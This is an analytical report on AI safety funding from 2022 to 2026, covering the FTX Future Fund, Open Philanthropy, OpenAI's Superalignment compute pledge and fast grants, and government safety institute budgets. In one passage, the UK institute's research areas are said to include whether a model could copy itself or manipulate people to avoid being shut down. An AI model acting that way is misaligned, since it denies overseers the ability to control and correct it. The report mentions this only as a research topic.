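People often misuse the most widely quoted figure for the Future Fund, $160 million. Kahn reports it as the total the fund said it had awarded by 1 September 2022. It covers every cause, including pandemic vaccines, economic growth and the effective altruism movement. About a fifth of it, $32 million, was for AI safety.

A summary in Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* gives about $160 million as the committed grants left unpaid when FTX collapsed, but the fund had already paid some of that money. One outside guess at the time was that FTX had paid about $100 million of its pledges. That guess started from $190 million in pledges, reached by adding about $30 million from a separate list of regrants to the $160 million. This almost certainly counts the regrants twice. The fund's June total of $132 million already included them, and the roughly $25 million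 in further grants it expected to make soon would bring that total to $157 million, close to the $160 million. The wiki page also pairs the June total with a $32 million estimate for AI that runs to August, which makes AI's share look larger than it was.

Some pledges never became grants. Kahn reported that the fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems. The website's director, Max Roser, said that its board had turned down the offer after its own checks and that it had never received any money.

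### Bankruptcy and its effects

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned and said it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some payments made shortly before the filing, so that its creditors share the losses more evenly. Recipients had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August. Grantees who had received only a first instalment could not count on the rest. ProPublica, a news organisation, had a $5 million grant from a separate Bankman-Fried family foundation. It received the first payment in February, then learned that the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. It told its staff that it would continue the work with other money.

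Returned grants are hard to count. If a safety group received $500,000 from FTX in September 2022, repaid it a year later and then received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy to make up for the loss, only the second grant should count, but a list of awards would show both. The estimate of $32 million avoids most of this problem by leaving out donations made after 1 August, though it may still include instalments that never arrived.

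Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it had to decide how many of FTX's grantees to support. According to Longterm Wiki, it opened emergency applications for groups that had lost Future Fund money and worked in its long-term areas, including AI risk, and it looked for other major donors to help. It also paused most new grants in those areas. Meanwhile, a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, reduced Moskovitz's fortune, which funded Open Philanthropy. Kahn gave an estimate of $6.8 billion for his wealth that November.

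The pause ended on 30 January 2023. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, wrote that the bar for grants had risen because there were more groups to fund and less money from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy estimated that only about 55% of its past longtermist grants would have cleared the new bar. It still expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funding.

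Open Philanthropy continued to make AI grants during the pause. Its database lists about $12 million in AI grants dated November and December 2022, including $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Some of these grants were probably in preparation before FTX failed. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022 for all its causes, more than in any earlier year. AI made up about 11% of that.

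Even at $32 million, the Future Fund's AI safety awards were less than half of Open Philanthropy's $72 million for the year. The fund's collapse still mattered because few other donors could give as much. At the end of 2022, a safety group that wanted several million dollars a year had to get it from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn or a company.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

FTX also bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among Anthropic's first investors, and FTX invested later, when the company was already operating. FTX's purchase was more than fifteen times what the Future Fund awarded to AI safety. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the purchase was an investment rather than a grant, although Anthropic described itself as putting safety first.

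FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic bought equity, so it belongs in a separate column. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the shares to repay creditors. Anthropic could use the money to train and sell AI models, so only the part it spent on safety research counts as AI safety funding, and that part belongs under the company's own spending.

An investment like this can lead to safety grants later. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that critics are right to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but he thinks Anthropic would have raised a similar amount without him. Under that policy, the money should be counted when Tallinn gives it away. Wealth made in AI has since become a much larger source of safety grants, including for Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving.

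## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment pledge and fast grants

In July 2023 OpenAI promised part of its computing power to a single safety problem. The company did not put a dollar value on the promise, but it was probably worth more per year than any donor was then giving to AI safety. Five months later OpenAI announced a much smaller programme of outside grants, worth $10 million.

### What OpenAI promised

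In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI states the pledge twice on the page, in different words. At the top, it says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It then calls the new team its chief bet in basic research and says it expects many other teams to contribute.

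In the first wording, "this effort" most naturally means the new team and its project. In the second, the compute is for a problem, so anyone at OpenAI working on it could use the compute. Leike gave both versions in one sentence when Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, asked about the team. He said the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence" (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*).

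OpenAI was clearer about what the pledge left out. It wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. The pledge therefore covered only one part of AI safety in the narrow sense.

The team wanted so much compute because it planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert and then run it on a very large scale. Leike told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the team most liked methods that improve with more compute, such as having AI assistants help people judge work that is too complicated to judge unaided. But he also said that the team had nothing ready to run at scale yet. Light use of the compute in the first year or two would have fitted the plan, so leaving most of it until late was not unreasonable in itself.

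### What "secured to date" means

Leike told Wiblin that the 20% referred to everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus everything it had ordered. That fixes the base in July 2023 and excludes later purchases. One of Wiblin's listeners had already pointed out that a fixed amount becomes a smaller share each year as the company grows. Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, and that the increase was much more than threefold.

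Many people thought the pledge was bigger than it was. The South China Morning Post reported it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", leaving out "to date". In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin said OpenAI was devoting 20% of its computational resources. Anyone who relied on either could have expected a fifth of everything OpenAI used until 2027.

According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a person familiar with the team's work said nobody had told the team how to calculate its 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

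### The pledge in dollars

The announcement did not include the amount of compute OpenAI had secured, so any dollar value has to be based on estimates of its spending. The calculations below value compute at what OpenAI paid for it and do not adjust for falling compute prices. Most of that spending was rent, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024.

The low estimate uses 2022 spending. Futurism quotes a breakdown of OpenAI's costs that year, which included $416 million for computing and data. If all of that went to computing, and OpenAI had secured only one more year at that rate, 20% would be $83 million, or $21 million a year over four years. This is almost certainly too low, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and OpenAI's need for compute then grew very quickly.

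The middle estimate needs a figure for 2023, which has to be inferred from 2022 and 2024. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 at $6.8 billion, with $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for serving customers. It warned that the numbers come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. It also had to guess that OpenAI had spread its research compute costs over two years. Spending grew about fourfold a year from $416 million in 2022 to $6.8 billion in 2024, which gives roughly $1.7 billion for 2023. If the compute OpenAI had in hand or on order in July 2023 was worth one year of spending at that rate, 20% of it is $340 million, or $85 million a year over four years.

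The high estimate is based on Fortune's report that Microsoft's expanded partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 included as much as $10 billion in new capital. If Microsoft paid all of it, and OpenAI spent every dollar on compute and had placed all the orders by July, 20% would be $2 billion, or $500 million a year. None of these assumptions is likely to hold in full.

Many people understood the pledge as 20% of all OpenAI's compute, which would be worth far more. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including some sales and administrative charges. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Adding the $6.8 billion for 2024 brings the three-year total to about $74 billion.

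| Reading of the pledge | Base | Value of 20% | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at the 2022 rate | $416 million | $83 million | $21 million |
| One year at the 2023 rate, spread over four years | $1.7 billion | $340 million | $85 million |
| One year at the 2023 rate, with 20% of it in each of four years | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $340 million |
| All of Microsoft's new capital | $10 billion | $2 billion | $500 million |
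| All compute, 2024 to 2026 only | $74 billion | $14.8 billion | $4.9 billion |

The second row seems the best guess for what OpenAI wrote, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of four or more in either direction. Its figure is nearly twice the $46 million or so that Open Philanthropy awarded in AI grants in 2023, so the pledge was large by the field's standards even on a modest reading.

The pledge was a small and shrinking share of OpenAI's compute spending. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, that spending is growing threefold a year, so any fixed amount falls by two-thirds each year as a share of it. At $85 million a year, the pledge equals about 1.3% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, 0.5% in 2025 and 0.2% in 2026. Even $500 million a year would be 1% of the 2026 figure.

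### The fast grants

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and were open to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants did not need previous experience in alignment.

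These terms were generous for the field. The median project grant in FLI's 2015 round was about $130,000, often for three years, so a student on an OpenAI fellowship could receive more in one year than a typical FLI project received in total. But $10 million could pay for only 100 of the smallest grants or five of the largest.

OpenAI listed the topics that interested it most:

- Weak-to-strong generalization asks how a powerful model behaves when its training relies on a weaker supervisor, as it would if people had to supervise a superhuman system.
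- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI suggested that it might lead to an AI lie detector.
- Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

It also welcomed projects on honesty, resistance to hostile inputs, tests of models, and whether the reasoning a model writes out matches how it reached its answer. The list closely follows the Superalignment team's own agenda. Kahn reports that the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. The grants paid outside researchers to work on problems that OpenAI had chosen.

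OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024 and promised an answer within four weeks. According to *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI's page of answers for applicants, winners only had to send a short progress email every quarter and make their results public at the end. They could also join a chat group with OpenAI researchers, a form of help that funding totals don't include. OpenAI hoped to pay students' compute money to them directly, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. A count based on university accounts would miss any money paid this way.

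One tally of AI safety grants for 2024 includes $9.9 million from this programme, almost all of what OpenAI had announced. A few individual awards are easy to trace. The University of Virginia's engineering school reports that a fast grant supported a project by its researcher Yu Meng, who works on aligning evolving AI systems with human values. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a paper on training models for tasks too hard for people to supervise, also acknowledges the programme.

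That paper shows that an acknowledgement is weak evidence of who paid for research. It came out in March 2024, within weeks of the application deadline, so the grant probably covered little of the work. The acknowledgements also list Microsoft, a Google doctoral fellowship, the US National Science Foundation and the nonprofit Convergent Research. Splitting the paper's cost among the five funders would be guesswork, and counting papers that mention OpenAI would credit the company with research that others mostly paid for.

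There is also some doubt about who paid. By one account, at least half of the $10 million came from Schmidt's philanthropy, while OpenAI ran and publicised the programme. If so, no more than about $5 million of the $9.9 million should be counted as AI company funding, and the rest as philanthropy.

### The team breaks up

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff revolted, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no role in directing the team after that, and that nobody else on it had enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute.

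Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Leike explained the decision in public posts, writing that over the previous few months "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and crucial research was getting harder to do. Leike also wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

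Kahn published a fuller account on 21 May, based on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute. The team got a far smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

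All of these people spoke anonymously and were close to one side of the dispute. But they agreed on the main point, both with each other and with what Leike had said under his own name. They differed only on timing, with five saying that the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman and one saying that it had been there from the start. OpenAI's exit agreements also let the company take back the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. Given the clause, little can be concluded from how few people complained openly.

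OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already thanked Leike in a post and said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. They wanted close testing of the models then in development and less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. This was a different programme from the one the pledge was meant to fund.

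More people left over the summer. In August, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that, according to former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, nearly half of the staff who had once worked on long-term risks were gone. Some former Superalignment researchers who stayed may have continued similar work on other teams, so the end of the team does not mean that OpenAI stopped funding this work.

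### What became of the promise

Five US senators asked Altman in a letter of 22 July 2024 whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it did use (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, his reply did not have to include one.

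Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces a 1 August post in which Altman said much the same. Both versions are looser than the 2023 announcement in nearly every term.

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
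| Share | 20% | at least 20% | at least 20% |
| Share of what | compute secured to date | computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "the computing resources" |
| Purpose | superintelligence alignment | AI safety | safety efforts |
| Recipients | the new team, with many teams contributing | the whole company | the whole company |
| Period | four years | several years | none given |

OpenAI has a point that the compute was not promised only to the Superalignment team. It wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and within weeks Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for the team. The change of purpose from superintelligence alignment to "safety efforts" is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI distinguished superintelligence alignment from its other safety work, and Leike told Filan that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were working on improving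 how current models behave. If the compute they used counts as "safety efforts", OpenAI could have met much of its restated promise with work it was doing anyway.

Whether OpenAI has broken its promise depends on whether one judges it by the pledge's original wording or by its purpose. The wording gives OpenAI four years, until July 2027, and does not require any particular amount before then. On the middle estimate above, the whole pledge is worth $340 million, which OpenAI now spends on compute in about two and a half days, so it could still meet the wording very cheaply. But the pledge was meant to support a research plan that needed compute while the team existed. Insiders have given strong evidence that it did not do so, and OpenAI has offered no figures to rebut them.

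Later statements do not settle how much compute OpenAI devoted to alignment. In 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's safety institute created for independent research. In the same announcement, OpenAI said labs are in a unique position to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and "significant compute", but it did not say how much compute it uses for that work. Anthropic did give a figure, estimating the share at about 6% of its R&D compute for one week of July 2026.

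### How to count the two programmes

The fast grants are easy to count because their total, their year and some of their recipients are known. The main open question is how to divide the credit between OpenAI and Schmidt. The grants make up about 9% of the 2024 tally that includes them, which is $111 million for all funders.

The compute pledge was worth far more on paper, but it has no comparable record. Adding $85 million to the tally for one year of the pledge would bring the total to $196 million and raise the two OpenAI programmes' combined share from 9% to 48%. Adding $500 million instead would bring the total to $611 million and their share to 83%. Including the pledge could therefore make a field that depends mostly on philanthropy appear to depend mostly on one company, though the people who were supposed to use the compute say they never received it.

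Leaving the pledge out amounts to entering zero, which is also wrong. The team had some compute every quarter, and OpenAI paid the 25 or so remaining members until it disbanded the team, then kept paying those it moved elsewhere. Zero still seems the smaller of the two errors. It is better to exclude the pledge, because no disbursement is known, and to estimate OpenAI's safety spending from its staff and the compute they probably used.

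## 2023 to 2026: government AI safety institutes and their budgets

Public spending on AI safety is hard to count, even though governments publish budgets and accounts. A safety institute is usually a small team inside a large department, and the sums that ministers announce for it may cover one year or five. The UK's institute has the most money and the fullest public record.

### How Britain's taskforce became an institute

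In April 2023 the British prime minister and technology secretary announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, like the ones behind ChatGPT.) Safety was only part of its purpose. Ministers made it responsible for speeding up the country's capability in the technology, and hoped it would help Britain build and adopt safe AI, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The same announcement mentioned a separate £900 million for compute.

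Two months later the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair, and the government gave the taskforce the job of leading AI safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeats the "initial £100 million" announced in April, so adding the two announcements together would count the same money twice and give £200 million.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that a public body is worth funding even though companies already do safety research. It says that companies' work has no common standard of quality, and that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because those tests need very sensitive knowledge. The British state therefore both funds and carries out most of the institute's work. The government promised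 to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

By January 2024 the institute had tripled its technical research team, according to the trade association techUK (2024), and had hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing models for social harms.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the international AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is equal to more than a quarter of the taskforce's £100 million. The summit was a diplomatic event that paid for very little research. It probably helped other countries decide to found institutes, but it seems best to leave its cost out of the safety funding totals.

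### Britain's yearly figure

Four published amounts describe the institute's money, and each needs a different treatment before it can stand for one year.

| Published | Amount | Period | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | start-up money, end date unclear | £50 million if it lasted two years |
| Before July 2026 | £66 million | each financial year | £66 million |
| June 2025 | £240 million | probably 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million |
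| October 2026 | £120 million extra | not stated | £30 million if spread over the same four years |

The £66 million figure is the most useful because the AI Security Institute gives it on its own website as funding per financial year. The institute took its present name in February 2025. At the October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, that is $89 million, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy awarded in AI grants in 2023.

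The £240 million comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and Highways Magazine gives the years for the £2 billion as 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's part covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, 9% less than £66 million before adjusting for inflation. The settlement may therefore have been a small cut, although it sounded like a large increase. The £240 million may also leave out some of the institute's money, such as grants paid from another budget.

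HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million on 24 October for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no period beside the figure. Spread over the four years of the settlement, it would raise the average to £90 million a year, or about $121 million. If it starts in April 2027 and runs for the remaining three years, the institute would get £100 million a year over that time. Spending it all in one year would bring that year's total to £180 million, which seems unlikely for a body that had only a little over 100 technical staff.

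These figures are all budgets. It is less clear what the institute actually spent in each year since 2023, but the amounts probably differed. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) shows that the institute's parent department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, roughly 5% of its budget. The same percentage underspend at the institute would reduce £66 million to about £63 million, and a new institute that is still hiring could easily underspend by more.

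The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027* divides £917.8 million of day-to-day spending among five lines, none of them specific to the institute. The largest is £368.8 million for core administration. The department also warned that ministers might move unspent money between programmes during the year.

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science and technology department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The old department's accounts will not cover the institute after that point.

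### What the money buys

By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The institute also maintains Inspect, free software for testing AI models.

The institute's £66 million budget comes to at most £660,000 (about $890,000) for each of its 100 technical staff, far more than any civil service salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute hires good people even though it pays less than private companies. Much of the budget must therefore go on other things, such as policy and operations staff, outside contractors, compute and grants, so an estimate based on researchers alone would understate the institute's cost.

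The institute's £66 million annual budget doesn't include its priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use those machines too, so only part of that sum should count as AI safety spending. For example, if the programmes last five years and the institute uses 2% of them (both numbers are invented), its access would be worth £6 million a year, about a tenth of its budget.

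Grant figures may overstate what the government itself spends. In 2025 the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That would fund at least 25 projects if the money is all paid out. The institute puts its wider grant funding at more than £15 million, but it describes this as money it can "mobilize", which may include money from partners. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the institute's Alignment Project is company money, even though a government body distributes it.

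The institute's most valuable resource may be the free access companies give it to test models before release. A private laboratory with the same budget might not get that access. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to demand models and depends on the companies' goodwill. If a large developer withdrew, the institute could do much less with the same budget.

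### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the British summit. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the U.S. AI Safety Institute, out of about $1.46 billion for the whole agency. The institute also received about $10 million in 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of federal money for improving government technology. Counting only the appropriation could therefore miss half of the money available that year.

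President Biden asked for nearly $48 million for 2025. Congress instead passed a full-year stopgap law that kept most agencies near their 2024 levels, so the large increase did not happen. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a turn away from regulation. The center would be industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess the AI systems of foreign rivals.

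Congress seems to have kept the ceiling at $10 million for 2026, so the center began the year with more duties but roughly its original appropriation, about a ninth of the British budget. At the $300,000 per researcher that Farquhar assumed for companies in 2016, the full $10 million would pay for 33 researchers.

The appropriation probably understates what the United States contributes. CAISI can draw on NIST scientists and on weapons and computer security experts at other agencies, whose salaries come from other budgets. More than 200 companies, universities and other groups also joined a consortium to advise the original institute. Nobody has put a dollar value on that help, and $10 million is still the best single figure for what the US government pays for the center itself.

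### Canada's commitment as a yearly figure

One compilation of institute budgets lists about $36.5 million for Canada, $19.7 million for Australia and $10 million for the United States. These are probably accurate conversions of what each government announced, but they cover different lengths of time, so they can't be compared directly.

Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The conversion to a yearly figure has two steps:

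1. Divide the commitment by its length. C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year.
2. Convert the currency. At US$0.73 to the Canadian dollar, C$10 million is US$7.3 million.

The compilation's $36.5 million is the whole five-year sum, converted at the same exchange rate. Australia's $19.7 million matches the A$29.9 million its government announced in late 2025, converted at about US$0.66 per Australian dollar. If that money covers four years, as Australian budget measures often do, it comes to about US$4.9 million a year. The American $10 million covers one year.

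| | Announced total | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $36.5 million | $7.3 million |
| Australia | $19.7 million | $4.9 million |
| United States | $10 million | $10 million |

The United States moves from last place to first, and Canada drops to second, still ahead of Australia.

Assuming that a multi-year budget is spent evenly usually gives the wrong figure for the first year. Canada's fiscal year ends on 31 March, so the institute existed for less than five months of 2024-25. Even at its average rate from the first day, it would have spent less than C$4 million by then. New institutes also take time to hire, which pushes spending towards the end of the period. This doesn't affect the five-year total, but it could shift the Canadian figure by several million dollars in a comparison of funders in 2025.

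### The other institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK. For several of them, the announced sum is for a larger programme or for an organisation that existed before it was called a safety institute.

| Body | Announced amount | Period | Rough yearly figure | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | five years from 2024 | $7.3 million | part of the money goes to research run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation |
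| Australia | A$29.9 million | probably four years | $4.9 million | due to start work in early 2026 |
| EU AI Office | about €46.5 million | unclear | unclear | more than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Japan | no separate figure | | | opened in 2024 inside a public technology agency |
| South Korea | no separate figure | | | opened in 2024 inside a public research institute, with plans for about 30 staff |
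| Singapore | S$50 million | from 2022, probably five years | $7.5 million | an existing university centre took on the role in 2024 |
| India | ₹205 million | five years | $0.5 million | a network of institutions, announced in January 2025 |

These amounts are what governments have promised, not what the institutes have spent. The Canadian and Australian rows are the firmest, and the European and Singaporean rows are weaker. Anyone who needs an exact amount should confirm it in the government's own budget papers.

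The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that pays mostly for computing power, start-ups and training, has a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. Only ₹205 million of that, or 0.2%, is for safe and trusted AI, so counting the whole budget as AI safety spending would overstate India's spending by a factor of about 500.

Singapore's S$50 million went to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University two years before the centre became the country's safety institute. The centre also works on other areas, such as privacy technology, so the yearly $7.5 million is an upper limit for AI safety. The EU AI Office has an even broader role, enforcing the EU's AI Act and promoting the use of AI. Only one of its five original units had safety in its name, though some of the staff who enforce the rules on the most capable models do similar work.

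The yearly figures for the four countries that have them add up to about $20 million. With $10 million for the United States and $89 million for the UK, the total is $119 million, three-quarters of it from the UK. This leaves out the EU, Japan and South Korea. If the EU spent its whole €46.5 million in a single year, that would add about $50 million and reduce the British share to a little over half. Government funding of safety institutes in this period therefore came largely from the UK, and a change in British policy could halve the total.

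### How much of a security institute's budget is AI safety?

In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name* called the change quite a significant step, noting that the institute had originally set out to examine and test every new type of AI.

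There is a good case for counting the institute's whole budget as AI safety in the narrow sense. That sense includes work on weapons and major cyberattacks, and the institute kept its work on AI systems that escape control after it was renamed. Its research areas under its new name include alignment, control and autonomy, which covers whether a model could copy itself or manipulate people to avoid being shut down. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark still described its job as researching the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

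Costs are also hard to separate. A team that tries to break a model's safeguards may use the same methods whether the forbidden request concerns a nerve agent or a fraud scheme, and the same managers and lawyers support both projects. Dropping the fraud work would save the institute little, so it may be fairer to treat that work as a by-product.

One reason to count only part of the institute's budget is that Kyle's list also includes fraud and child sexual abuse. These are terrible crimes, but criminals can commit them with fairly ordinary AI tools, and preventing them is closer to content moderation, which is AI safety only in the broad sense. Ministers have kept such crimes in the institute's remit. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, listed criminal misuse among the institute's concerns, along with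 cyber, chemical and biological risks and autonomous systems. Two of the institute's seven example research areas, human influence and societal resilience, also extend well beyond severe harm. Resilience, for example, includes helping society cope as ordinary organisations adopt AI.

Five of the seven areas (cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy) fall mostly or wholly within the narrow sense of AI safety. If every area cost the same, which is surely untrue, those five would take roughly £47 million of the £66 million budget. Adding half of each of the other two areas would give £57 million. The choice of definition therefore changes the total by up to £19 million a year. The uncertainty about the new settlement is larger, since the institute could receive anything from £60 million to £100 million a year depending on when the extra money arrives. It seems reasonable to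 count the whole budget and give £47 million as a low figure.

The extra money for AI in October 2026 needs a stricter rule for what counts as AI safety funding. In *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the London newspaper City AM described the package as more than £700 million "for AI safety and British tech firms". The institute's £120 million is about a sixth of that. HM Treasury also announced £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million for two programmes that use AI to strengthen cyber defences. Most of this biosecurity and cyber money pays for using AI to improve safety, which would be useful against a natural epidemic or a human hacker. Including both sums would more than triple the £120 million. Some of this money may well reduce harm from advanced AI, but nobody has estimated how much.

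The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The companies' actual spending may be far lower, because they value credits at the price they charge customers rather than the cost of supplying them. The credits are also for detecting diseases rather than making models safe, so they shouldn't be counted as company spending on AI safety.

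The case for counting the American center's whole budget as safety funding is weaker. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models and checked how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The security tests are at least partly AI safety work, but the price comparison serves trade policy. But excluding half of CAISI's budget would remove only $5 million a year, about a fifth of the amount in doubt in the British figures.

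## 2019 to 2026: public research grants and the universities' own contribution

"Academic funding" can mean outside grants spent at universities or the universities' own money. Funders usually publish their grants, but universities rarely publish what they contribute.

### What a grant leaves the university to pay

Universities and their funders share overheads, the costs of buildings, libraries and administrators that a university cannot assign to a single project. Some funders limit how much of these costs they will cover. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, allows no more than 10% in its 2026 call for interpretability research, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026).

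Suppose a project needs $600,000 for salaries and compute, and the university's real overheads add 50% to that (both numbers are invented). If the cap applies to the $600,000, the funder pays $660,000 and the university covers the remaining $240,000, more than a quarter of the full cost. The grant database shows only the $660,000.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of computer science at American universities. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets no special cap on overheads, but it forbids applicants to offer a contribution of their own. This stops rich universities from buying an advantage. It also means the proposals don't record what universities contribute, even when a professor works on the project during term at the university's expense.

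### American public money

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was NSF's first grant programme devoted to AI safety by name. It had $20 million, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only American universities, colleges and nonprofits could apply. NSF ruled out research on defending systems against attackers, and research that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate.

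A quarter of the $20 million was private. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which passed it on to researchers, and taxpayers supplied the other $15 million. The $111 million tally for 2024 includes NSF's full $10 million for that year as government funding, although some of it came from Open Philanthropy.

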